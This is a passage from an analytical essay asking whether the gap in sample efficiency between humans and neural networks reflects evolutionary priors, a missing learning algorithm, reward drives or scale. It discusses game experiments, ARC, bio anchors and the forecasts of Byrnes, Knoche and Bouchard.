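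Smith also describes a model he developed with Bill Thompson and Simon Kirby, which shows why inherited preferences about grammar might exist but remain weak. If many people slightly prefer a form, culture can amplify that preference until nearly everyone uses the form. A child who shares the preference then has a small advantage when the evidence is ambiguous. But because the form is so common, any child will hear plenty of examples, so a strong preference is no better than a weak one.

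If language is partly old and partly new in this way, we can't tell whether children learn it well because of inherited knowledge or a better learning method. Sutskever is right to put more weight on mathematics and programming.

### A platform game without the usual cues

Video games are even newer than programming, and people often learn one in a few minutes. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much of this speed comes from prior knowledge by making that knowledge unusable. They built a game in which the player must carry a key to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players could see all of these things but were not told the goal. The researchers then made several versions with the same layout and shortest route, and had 120 people play each one. Nobody played more than once.

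| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain colored blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream in place of dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
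| Plain blocks for the objects, hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these kinds of visual cue hidden together | 20 | 40 |

When the objects were plain blocks, players could no longer recognize the key. In the original game, nearly everyone picked it up before going to the door, but with blocks only 42 of 120 people reached it first. They could still tell that a block was worth visiting. The decoys removed this cue too, and players took another 3.4 minutes as a result. The version where every platform looked different was hard because players could not apply what they had learned about one platform to the next. General assumptions, such as that distinct objects matter and that similar things behave alike, therefore helped more than knowing what a key is for.

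With all the visual cues hidden, people moved around almost at random. Many gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay, and many who finished said they could do so only by memorizing the game. The 20-minute average covers only people who finished, so it probably understates the difficulty.

These players still had a lot of prior knowledge, such as that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left. In separate versions, rotating the screen by 90 degrees or reversing the keys raised the average time to about 3 minutes. Players presumably also knew that a game has a goal and that moving up or to the right usually means progress. Dubey and colleagues tried a version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and found it extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

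Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program, but the main game was too large for it, so they used a simpler one. Forty people finished the simpler game in just under a minute, or about 3,000 inputs. With altered graphics, another 40 people took about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. The program needed about 4 million inputs for either version. It used curiosity-driven exploration, meaning it received extra reward for reaching situations it could not predict. Hiding the meaning of objects, adding decoys or disguising the platforms made no significant difference to its performance, since it had no prior knowledge of these things. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to the assumptions built into its convolutional network.

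People thus needed about 1,300 times fewer inputs than the program in the simpler game. Hiding the visual cues in the harder game slowed people about 11-fold, to 20 minutes. At 3,000 inputs a minute, that is 60,000 inputs, still nearly 70 times fewer than the program used on the simpler game. The comparison is rough, and programs have improved since 2018, but visual knowledge seems to explain much of the human advantage, though not all of it. The rest could come from the knowledge the players kept, from better memory and exploration, or both.

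Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the robot should go to the princess, and went straight there. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program that starts with objects and goals

If people are quick because of what they already know, a program given similar knowledge should be quick too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, EMPA. Its built-in assumptions are that a game contains kinds of objects, that objects affect each other only when they touch, that some chase or avoid others, and that the player wins or loses when the last object of some kind disappears. It isn't told which objects do what in a particular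 game.

EMPA learns in a cycle:

1. It considers possible descriptions of the game and uses Bayes' rule to find the ones that best explain what it has seen.
2. It looks for pairs of objects that it has never seen touch and makes a plan to bring them together, because this is where it can learn most.
3. It uses its best description to imagine what would happen after different moves, and heads for whatever looks useful for winning or for learning more.

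A game with 10 kinds of objects has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. Picking one takes about 125 bits, so in principle a learner could do it with 125 yes-or-no observations, rather than millions of examples, if each observation ruled out half of the remaining possibilities.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Each game had several levels, and both people and programs saw the objects as plain colored blocks. People usually learned a game within 1,000 actions. The score combined the share of levels won with the number of levels won per action. EMPA did better than people on about two-thirds of the games, and its score was within a factor of 10 of the human score on 79 of the 90. Double DQN, a deep-learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. It typically touched deadly objects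 hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them, whereas people and EMPA needed only a handful of touches.

In a game called Bait, the player has to push boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, about as fast as the typical person. Double DQN won the first level just as quickly, but it needed 250,000 steps to win the first two and failed to win the others within a million.

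This is strong evidence that the right starting assumptions can let a model learn games that no ancestor ever played as fast as people do. But EMPA also learns differently from Double DQN, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of priors. EMPA's knowledge was useful only with a method that could exploit it. When Tsividis and colleagues kept that knowledge but made its exploration random instead of planned, EMPA failed on about as many games as Double DQN did.

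EMPA also had some advantages over people. It received a list of the objects and their positions, while people had to look at a screen. More importantly, its possible descriptions of a game use part of the language in which the games were written, so a correct description was almost guaranteed to be among them. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might not work as well in a world that fits its assumptions less closely. However, people had some knowledge that EMPA lacked, such as that games rarely have more than one way to win. A person who had found one way usually stopped looking for others, while EMPA sometimes kept looking.

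Networks can also get much closer to human speed without concepts of agents or goals. By 2024, EfficientZero V2, which learns its own model of a game and plans with it, could beat the usual human benchmark on a typical Atari game after about two hours of play. That is still slower than the few minutes people needed for the simpler games in this study, but it suggests planning accounts for part of the difference in speed.

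### Puzzles that reward good vision

Many of the rules in Chollet's ARC puzzles involve reflection, symmetry or falling objects, which are familiar to anyone who can see, although the puzzles were meant to avoid giving people the advantage of familiar content. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, therefore treated the puzzles as pictures. They trained a small vision network on 400 puzzles, with about 1,000 examples of each. For each new puzzle, the network then trained for about 70 seconds on the puzzle's two to four examples and flipped, rotated and recolored copies of them.

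The network had 18 million weights and had never seen a photograph or a sentence. It solved 54.5 percent of the new puzzles, and a combination of several networks solved 60.4 percent, about the same as the average person's 60.2. Much of the single network's score came from simple visual assumptions. The researchers represented positions in two dimensions, had the network process small patches instead of single squares, and trained it to apply the same rule when a picture moved or changed size. Together these changes raised its score by 27.7 percentage points, roughly doubling it.

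A person who solves a new ARC puzzle from three examples is therefore using a visual system that has already learned, or inherited, much of what the puzzle requires, so ARC is a poor test of learning in an unfamiliar domain. People still have an advantage. The network practiced on about 400,000 examples from the training puzzles, and the combined networks solved only 11.1 percent of ARC-2, a harder set on which the best human result is 100 percent.

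### New subjects and old circuits

The players in both game studies were adults, and a 25-year-old has been awake for roughly 146,000 hours. Nobody has genes for recognizing keys or ladders, so players must have learned about these. Their more general assumptions could have been inherited or learned. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants seem to acquire these assumptions in roughly the order of their importance in the game. Infants treat objects as connected wholes by two months and group things by similarity by three to five months, but they don't quickly recognize individual objects until about 18 to 24 months. An early start is consistent with inheritance, but we would also expect it if infants learn the most useful things first. Tsividis and colleagues leave open where people's prior knowledge comes from.

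The reuse of old brain circuits, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls neuronal recycling, causes a different problem for the test. Writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a brain region for it, so readers use a part of the visual cortex that would otherwise respond to things such as objects and faces. Arithmetic relies partly on areas that handle approximate quantities, which infants and monkeys can also judge. Dehaene's theory also explains why children who are learning to write often reverse their letters. They probably do so because the visual system treats a thing and its mirror image as the same, which helps them recognize an animal from either side but makes b and d hard to tell apart.

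A new subject can therefore benefit from very old preparation, so Sutskever can't assume that evolution contributed little to mathematics just because mathematics is recent. Dehaene also thinks that writing systems changed to suit the visual cortex, much as Chater and colleagues think languages adapted to the brain. But this theory is better at explaining why people can learn to read at all than why they need so few examples. A network trained on photographs also has edge and shape detectors to reuse when it learns letters. And it is harder to say what old circuit would help someone learn a programming concept such as recursion, in which a procedure calls itself.

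Schooling makes people look like faster learners than they would be on their own. Mathematicians took centuries to develop calculus, but a student now learns the basics in a year because teachers and textbooks leave out the dead ends and choose helpful exercises. The student therefore learns much more from each example than from a random one. This can't easily explain the student's advantage over a language model, though, because the model was trained on thousands of similar textbooks. A teacher, unlike a textbook, can see which step a student misunderstood and explain it again. How much this reduces the data a student needs is an open question, but the reduction would have to be very large to account for the whole difference.

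### Further skills after pretraining

Patel's essay avoids some of these problems by comparing an educated person with a model that has already finished pretraining. This comparison is his second reply to people who count evolution as pretraining, after his argument that the genome is too small to store a model's weights. If the trillions of tokens merely help a model catch up with what evolution gave people, the pretrained model should be able to learn further skills with about as little teaching as people need. But an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, and Patel argues that a pretrained model needs something like that.

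Patel's evidence comes from the companies that sell training data. They hire specialists for very narrow tasks, such as turning old documents into polished Word files or writing realistic securities filings. Patel says each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, who produce sample answers, explain their reasoning and write rules for grading. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. Sutskever similarly likens present models to a student who has practiced competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and says that one who did well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career.

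Patel also gives examples of physical skills. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, but millions of hours of recorded demonstrations haven't been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if all 16 years of earlier life count as training data, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much for their self-driving cars. These examples are weaker than the ones about office work because, as Sutskever suggests, people may have inherited much of what they need for vision and movement. A self-driving system also has to run on a computer that fits in the car, and it has to be much safer than a new teenage driver before a company can sell it.

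But models can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Given the manual for a programming language it has never seen, a model can often start writing programs at once. That looks much more like the educated person with a textbook than like 100 professors. Companies may also buy far more data than their models need. Patel himself explains that they have little reason to economize, because a company trains a skill once and can then use it in billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can be profitable. And many of a model's attempts at a task are practice, which requires computing power but no new information from people beyond a way to check the answers.

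The ARC experiment shows that training can sometimes work with very few examples too. Hu and colleagues updated their network's weights using only two to four examples of a new puzzle, and it often found the rule. The network did best when it was trained on each new puzzle separately. Training it on all of them together lowered its score by about 10 points, and the researchers suspect that the longer training made it forget some of what it had learned earlier.

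A model retains what it learns from a prompt only while the prompt stays in its context. An employee who spends a month on a new system remembers it the next year and gets better with practice. For a model to keep a skill, someone has to put the lesson back into its context every time or change its weights, and changing a large model's weights is the step that requires experts and thousands of attempts. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for lasting skills that take a person weeks or months to develop, and much weaker for tasks that someone could learn from a manual in an afternoon.

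## Does the gap still point to a missing ingredient once evolution is counted?

If a pretrained model needs far more teaching than an employee to master a new job, then pretraining has not given it everything that makes people quick learners. Evolution may have given people the rest, but the model still lacks it, and how hard it is to add depends on what children inherit.

### An inherited ingredient can still be missing

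Suppose, as before, that a network needs 10 billion words to match the command of language that a 12-year-old gets from 100 million, and that biologists traced the whole difference to the child's inheritance. The original comparison would have been unfair, because a network with the same inheritance would also need only 100 million words. But a network that starts with random weights would still need 10 billion, and the missing ingredient would be the inheritance.

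Samuel Knoche accepts this point, although he thinks known methods can close most of the gap. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, he writes that citing evolution alone only moves the question, because whatever people inherited must still do some specific job.

Even if evolution counts as pretraining, a network still lacks what evolution gave children unless it gets an equivalent from somewhere else, such as its design or its own pretraining. Counting evolution makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't by itself show that a pretrained network has what a child has.

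What a network lacks depends on what evolution contributed:

| Evolution's main contribution | What networks would lack | What we should expect to see | Could pretraining on human data replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific knowledge | Built-in concepts, such as objects and other minds | The human advantage shrinks in subjects too new for evolution | Mostly, because the data contain much of the same knowledge |
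| An architecture and learning rule | A way to turn a little experience into lasting skill | The advantage extends to new subjects and remains after pretraining | Partly, through in-context learning |
| Reward functions and drives | Signals that guide attention and show progress | A learner that explores improves greatly with the right rewards | For language, yes; for acting in the world, perhaps not |
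| Little that matters here | Size, sensory data or economical training | The gap closes without any new mechanism | Nothing inherited needs replacing |

These possibilities are compatible, and the truth may well combine several of them.

### Specific knowledge

Knoche emphasizes how much people know before they start a task. A child who hears the word "zebra" while looking at a striped animal already divides the world into animals, objects and actions, so the child only has to attach the word to an existing category. Similarly, he argues that a person who learns to drive in 30 hours has already had about two decades of pretraining. But most of that preparation happens after birth, so the driving example shows that prior knowledge can make learning fast, not that evolution supplied the knowledge.

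If the missing ingredient is knowledge, pretraining is a natural way to supply it. What infants seem to know may be harder to learn from text, because people seldom write down that a hidden ball still exists. But video shows this constantly, so a network could in principle learn it from recordings.

This hypothesis explains skill in programming and mathematics less well, because both are too recent for anyone to have inherited knowledge of them. The genome also has little room for knowledge that only humans have.

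### An architecture and learning rule

Byrnes thinks networks mainly lack a better learning algorithm, probably some form of model-based reinforcement learning. A system trained this way learns to predict the results of its actions and can use those predictions to test plans before acting.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone described another possibility to Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). A language model learns to predict only the next token, but the cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as a sight from a sound or a muscle movement from a thought. If so, a single experience could teach the cortex many predictions. Marblestone stresses that nobody knows whether the cortex works this way.

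Existing model-based programs show that this kind of learning can save a lot of data. Knoche describes Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained on 2,500 hours of recorded play in the video game Minecraft. It learned to simulate the game and then practiced inside its own simulation. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of decisions in a row, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it without ever playing the real game. It substantially outperformed earlier methods that used 100 times as much data. It also learned most of what actions do from only 100 hours of video with recorded key presses and mouse movements.

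Byrnes objects to leaving simulated practice out of the comparison. The board-game program AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself. If a later program learned the rules from only 100 real games and simulated the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games important. Simulated games aren't new data, so they don't count against a program's sample efficiency, but they show that the program learns differently from a person. A person playing one game a minute, without sleep, would need 76 years to play 40 million games. Either people learn much more from each game they imagine, or the brain runs simulations far faster than we notice, which Byrnes finds implausible.

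He also proposes a test that allows for everything a teenager has learned before driving. Any existing general learning algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books, then 30 hours of driving. He argues that if this produced a good driver, someone would have done it already, since it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

Knoche replied that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing, but that the necessary model might also be too big for a car's computer. He gives a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, possibly with a few standard additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer. Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times what the teenager needs. This ratio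 isn't a fair comparison of sample efficiency, because the program would start without the teenager's other experience. Still, a program that needed that much driving would not meet Byrnes's test.

Pretraining already provides part of a learning procedure, in-context learning, but what a model learns in context doesn't last. Knoche's earlier post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their past but can't form new memories. More pretraining data would not solve this if the weights stay fixed afterwards.

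Researchers have begun to change the architecture instead. In a design called Hope, some parts of the network keep updating their weights during use, at different speeds. Its developers taught language models Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material. With ordinary in-context learning, the model lost much of its Manchu when Kalamang was added, but a version with memory that updated at three speeds kept nearly all of it. The largest model with the full Hope design had only 1.3 billion weights, so it's unclear whether the method will work at the size of current models. If it does, the missing ingredient for lasting skills could be fairly similar to methods engineers already have.

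### Reward functions and drives

Marblestone guesses that AI researchers have neglected loss functions. They usually choose one simple goal, such as predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution produced many loss functions for different parts of the brain, and that genes switch them on at different stages of development, so that together they work as a curriculum.

He draws on a theory by Byrnes, in which innate circuits in the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby areas train the learning parts of the brain. His example is a fear of spiders:

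1. Something small and dark moves quickly toward the body, and an innate circuit causes a flinch.
2. Part of the amygdala, a region that can learn, is trained to predict the flinch from whatever was active in the cortex just before.
3. The cortex has a concept of spiders, which the word "spider" also activates. The word alone can now cause alarm.

For this to work, evolution only had to provide a crude detector and a way for the cortex to learn when the detector would respond. Neither had to be specific to a particular language. Similarly, Marblestone says he can feel ashamed at the thought of misrepresenting a famous scientist's theory on a podcast, though his genes contain nothing about scientists or podcasts.

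Such drives could take up very little of the genome. Patel suggested that a reward function is about one line of code, and that a brain might have a thousand such functions. At 50 characters a line, that is 50 kilobytes, less than 0.1% of the genome's constrained DNA. This estimate leaves out the detectors the code would rely on, such as those for faces or approaching insects. Marblestone thinks much of the genetic detail goes into wiring up these detectors and reflexes. Surveys of brain cells find many more unusual cell types in the innate regions than in the cortex, which fits his view, but they don't show how much data the drives save.

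The best evidence from machines concerns curiosity. In some Atari games the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves, so a program that explores at random may never find it. Agent57, which DeepMind introduced in 2020, was given an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and became the first program to beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. Curiosity let it learn things that other programs couldn't, but it still needed billions of frames of play, far more than a person needs.

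Marblestone concedes that language models learned language without the social drives that help infants learn it. He also thinks a capable learner may need only a few drives, such as curiosity and an interest in others, and that a system that starts as a language model may need even fewer. Its training data already reflects people's drives, because people wrote about what mattered to them. A robot that has to decide what to try next doesn't get this help. According to Knoche, Byrnes himself attributes the gap mostly to an undiscovered learning algorithm, not to rewards.

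### Causes other than inheritance

Knoche also offers explanations that don't depend on evolution. One is that a child receives far more than words. He estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits a second, after allowing for the overlap between them. By age 12 a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so the total is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. At 4 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens of text contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, a fifteenth as much. Much of the visual stream is repetitive, though, so its useful content is smaller than its total bit count.

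Byrnes replied that people who are blind from birth, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else, even though he estimates that vision makes up more than 99 percent of the brain's sensory input. *The data black hole at the center of AI* and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* make the same strong objection. Sight may help a child learn many things, but fast learning in general can't require a huge amount of sensory data.

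Children can also choose what to look at and ask about. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that a learner that always chose the most informative data could, in theory, need little enough of it to explain the whole gap. But what children actually choose doesn't look especially informative.

Size is a more promising explanation. A brain has about 150 trillion synapses, or 30 times as many as the 5 trillion weights that Patel attributes to frontier models, and larger networks learn more from the same data. His essay uses a formula from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, known as the Chinchilla paper, to work out how far this could go. It gives a language model's prediction error as

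error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. When developers divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data in the best way, the size term, A/N^α, equals β/α, or 0.82, times the data term, B/D^β. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times larger for the same total error. The amount of data could then shrink by a factor of

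1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

For Llama 3, the same calculation gives about 12. A comment on *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized* compares a roughly tenfold saving with a gap of 1,000 to a million times. If the true gap for language were only 100 times, a network of unlimited size would still leave a roughly tenfold gap. But the formula comes from models that saw little repeated text, and it could be wrong for an enormous network trained many times on a small collection of text.

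Developers have also had little reason to use less data while the internet supplied it cheaply. Knoche notes that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using four times as much new text. He also describes synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, whose developers paired related documents in a collection, trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other, and added the model's new documents to the training data. This achieved up to about 60 percent of the question-answering improvement gained from 20 times as much original text. The method needs extra computation, but it shows that ordinary training leaves useful information unused.

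None of these explanations requires an inherited prior, and several could be true at once. But the savings measured so far are much too small to close even a hundredfold gap.

### How hard would the ingredient be to find?

Baum's point that a short program can be hard to find applies to engineers as well as to evolution. An inherited learning rule might be as short as convolution and still take decades to discover. The weights of a frontier model, by contrast, are enormous, but engineers know a procedure that will find them given enough data and computation.

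Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* gives a rough scale for the computation involved. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) summarizes them. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation.

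| Anchor | Assumption | Median estimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Genome | Training has to set as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with years of experience per data point | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

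Most of the remaining weight went to three estimates based on the brain's processing power and the way networks improve with size. For evolution, Cotra assumed an average of 10²¹ animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, which she put at about 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years, this comes to

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor assumes engineers already have a design about as good as the brain's, while the evolution anchor assumes they must repeat the search that produced it. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹³, so two people could agree on how short the missing ingredient is and still disagree widely about how much computation it would take to find. The genome anchor falls between them partly because it assumes engineers can search with gradients, which are much more efficient than natural selection.

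Critics have disputed the evolution anchor in both directions. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists estimates of 10⁴⁵ FLOP if the animals' environment must also be simulated, and 10⁶⁰ if the simulation goes down to the molecules. The higher estimate is a poor guide to what engineers would need, because producing intelligence doesn't seem to require simulating molecules. Marius Hobbhahn would reduce the anchor's weight to 3 percent because evolution searches so inefficiently.

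In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a problem with the common argument that engineers with foresight should be able to produce intelligence because a blind process like evolution did. Any beings who consider this argument must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if almost no planets produce it. If evolution on Earth's scale produces intelligent life on only one planet in a million, the expected compute for the search is a million times the compute for one planet, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor* gives the same figure as the upper end of Ege Erdil's estimate of this effect.

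Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence less distorted by this selection effect, such as abilities that evolved more than once. Octopuses and some birds are only distantly related to us, but they also became good at solving problems. Marblestone mentions that birds may have evolved something like a cortex independently of mammals. If good learners evolved several times on one planet, they are probably not extremely hard to produce. This is weaker evidence about whatever made humans different, because that seems to have happened only once. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution either moderately or not at all, depending on how observers should reason about their own existence, which philosophers still dispute.

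*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that most of the premises of Cotra's forecast held up, including steady progress through larger amounts of computation, but that her median date of about 2050 now looks some 20 years too late. Her main mistake was assuming that better algorithms would make computation only 30 percent more effective each year, when the actual rate was about 200 percent. She had based her estimate partly on an old image-recognition task that had little room left for improvement. Including the growth in computing power, she expected effective computation to grow about 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year.

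Starting from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020, training computation that grows 10.7 times a year reaches the lifetime anchor in about 2025, compared with 2029 at Cotra's rate. Both dates count better algorithms as extra computation. Models have therefore had about as much computation as the lifetime anchor requires, but they still train on trillions of tokens. This counts against the idea that enough computation automatically gives a network human sample efficiency. If the trend continued, models would reach the evolution anchor in about 2037, but exponential growth in spending is not a safe assumption over that long a period.

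Engineers don't have to repeat evolution's search from the beginning. They can study the brains it produced, or pretrain networks on people's words and actions. Pretraining may be able to copy much of what evolution found without anyone discovering how it works.

### Byrnes, Bouchard and Knoche

Byrnes concludes from the gap, and from his reading of neuroscience, that someone will eventually find a much better algorithm, and that it could arrive suddenly. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes a scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months, using very little computation. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimates that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold no more than about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information, which would fit in the memory of a good gaming graphics card.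 He thinks such a card could probably run human-level AI at human speed, and perhaps train it.

One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes admits that very profitable breakthroughs rarely come many years after they first become possible, but he gives examples in *Foom & Doom 1*, including the suitcase with wheels. Such cases show that an algorithm could have been overlooked, although far more people are working to improve AI than ever worked to improve suitcases.

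A sudden arrival also requires the algorithm to need little computation from the start. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects any new method to become useful first on huge computer clusters. On that view, someone with a large cluster would have a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Knoche, too, thinks that training general AI would take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer card can provide. He points out that most known ways to save data, such as imagined practice and synthetic documents, use more computation. A future algorithm could be an exception, but the sample-efficiency gap is no reason to expect one.

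Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, takes the gap as evidence that general AI is far away. She argues that general intelligence requires fast, efficient learning, so a large collection of inefficiently learned skills doesn't qualify. Her *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists data efficiency as one of six problems and gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned from 971,000 recorded human games, or about 18.5 years of play, then played against itself for 60,000 years, by her figure. Knoche calculates 13,300 years from details in the AlphaStar paper, which is still far more than a professional player could fit into a lifetime.

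Bouchard puts the chance of general AI arriving before the end of 2032 at less than one in 1,000. This is hard to reconcile with her argument that nobody can predict when basic research problems will be solved. If the solution is short, as the genome suggests it could be, someone might find it next year or in 50 years. Not knowing how to close the gap is a reason to give a wide range of dates rather than almost ruling out the next few years.

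Knoche first wrote that Byrnes and Bouchard drew nearly opposite conclusions. After Byrnes objected that their views sounded compatible, Knoche changed the sentence to say that they disagree about what the missing algorithm means for risk and timing. It is quite possible both that nobody knows how to close the gap today and that someone will close it suddenly.

Knoche thinks that prior knowledge, model size, sensory data and economical training account for much of the gap, and that familiar methods such as world models and continual learning can close most of what remains. He is right that many popular comparisons exaggerate the gap. But he has not shown that his explanations account for all of it, and the arguments about blind people and unlimited model size weaken his explanations based on sensory data and model size. Byrnes grants that the brain could in theory be like an enormous language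 model, which would explain its sample efficiency. He rejects this for several reasons, including that brains keep learning throughout life and that cortical circuits look nothing like transformer layers.

Most current models also lack world models and continual learning. Knoche and Byrnes therefore agree that something is missing, and disagree mainly about how much of it researchers have already found. Larger experiments with designs such as Hope and Dreamer could help settle this.

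### What inefficient learners can do

A gap in sample efficiency does not limit what a model can do, because a model can train on far more data than any person receives. Models already score above 90 percent on a test of graduate-level science where experts average about 70 percent, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, and they contribute to research in mathematics and physics. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that by 2026 they were also close to being able to do tasks that take people a full day.

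These separate skills may not amount to general intelligence on Bouchard's definition, but that doesn't limit how useful or dangerous they are. Companies also hope to use them to find the missing ingredient. *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes a plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel leaves open whether this will work. The automated researchers would have to be good enough at research, but they wouldn't have to learn as efficiently as people.

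Knoche argues that even if models still needed 100 times as much data as people, they could automate many jobs quickly, because a company can spread the cost of training over many copies. People would keep an advantage in work where conditions change faster than a company can collect data and retrain its model, or where doing so would cost more than their wages.
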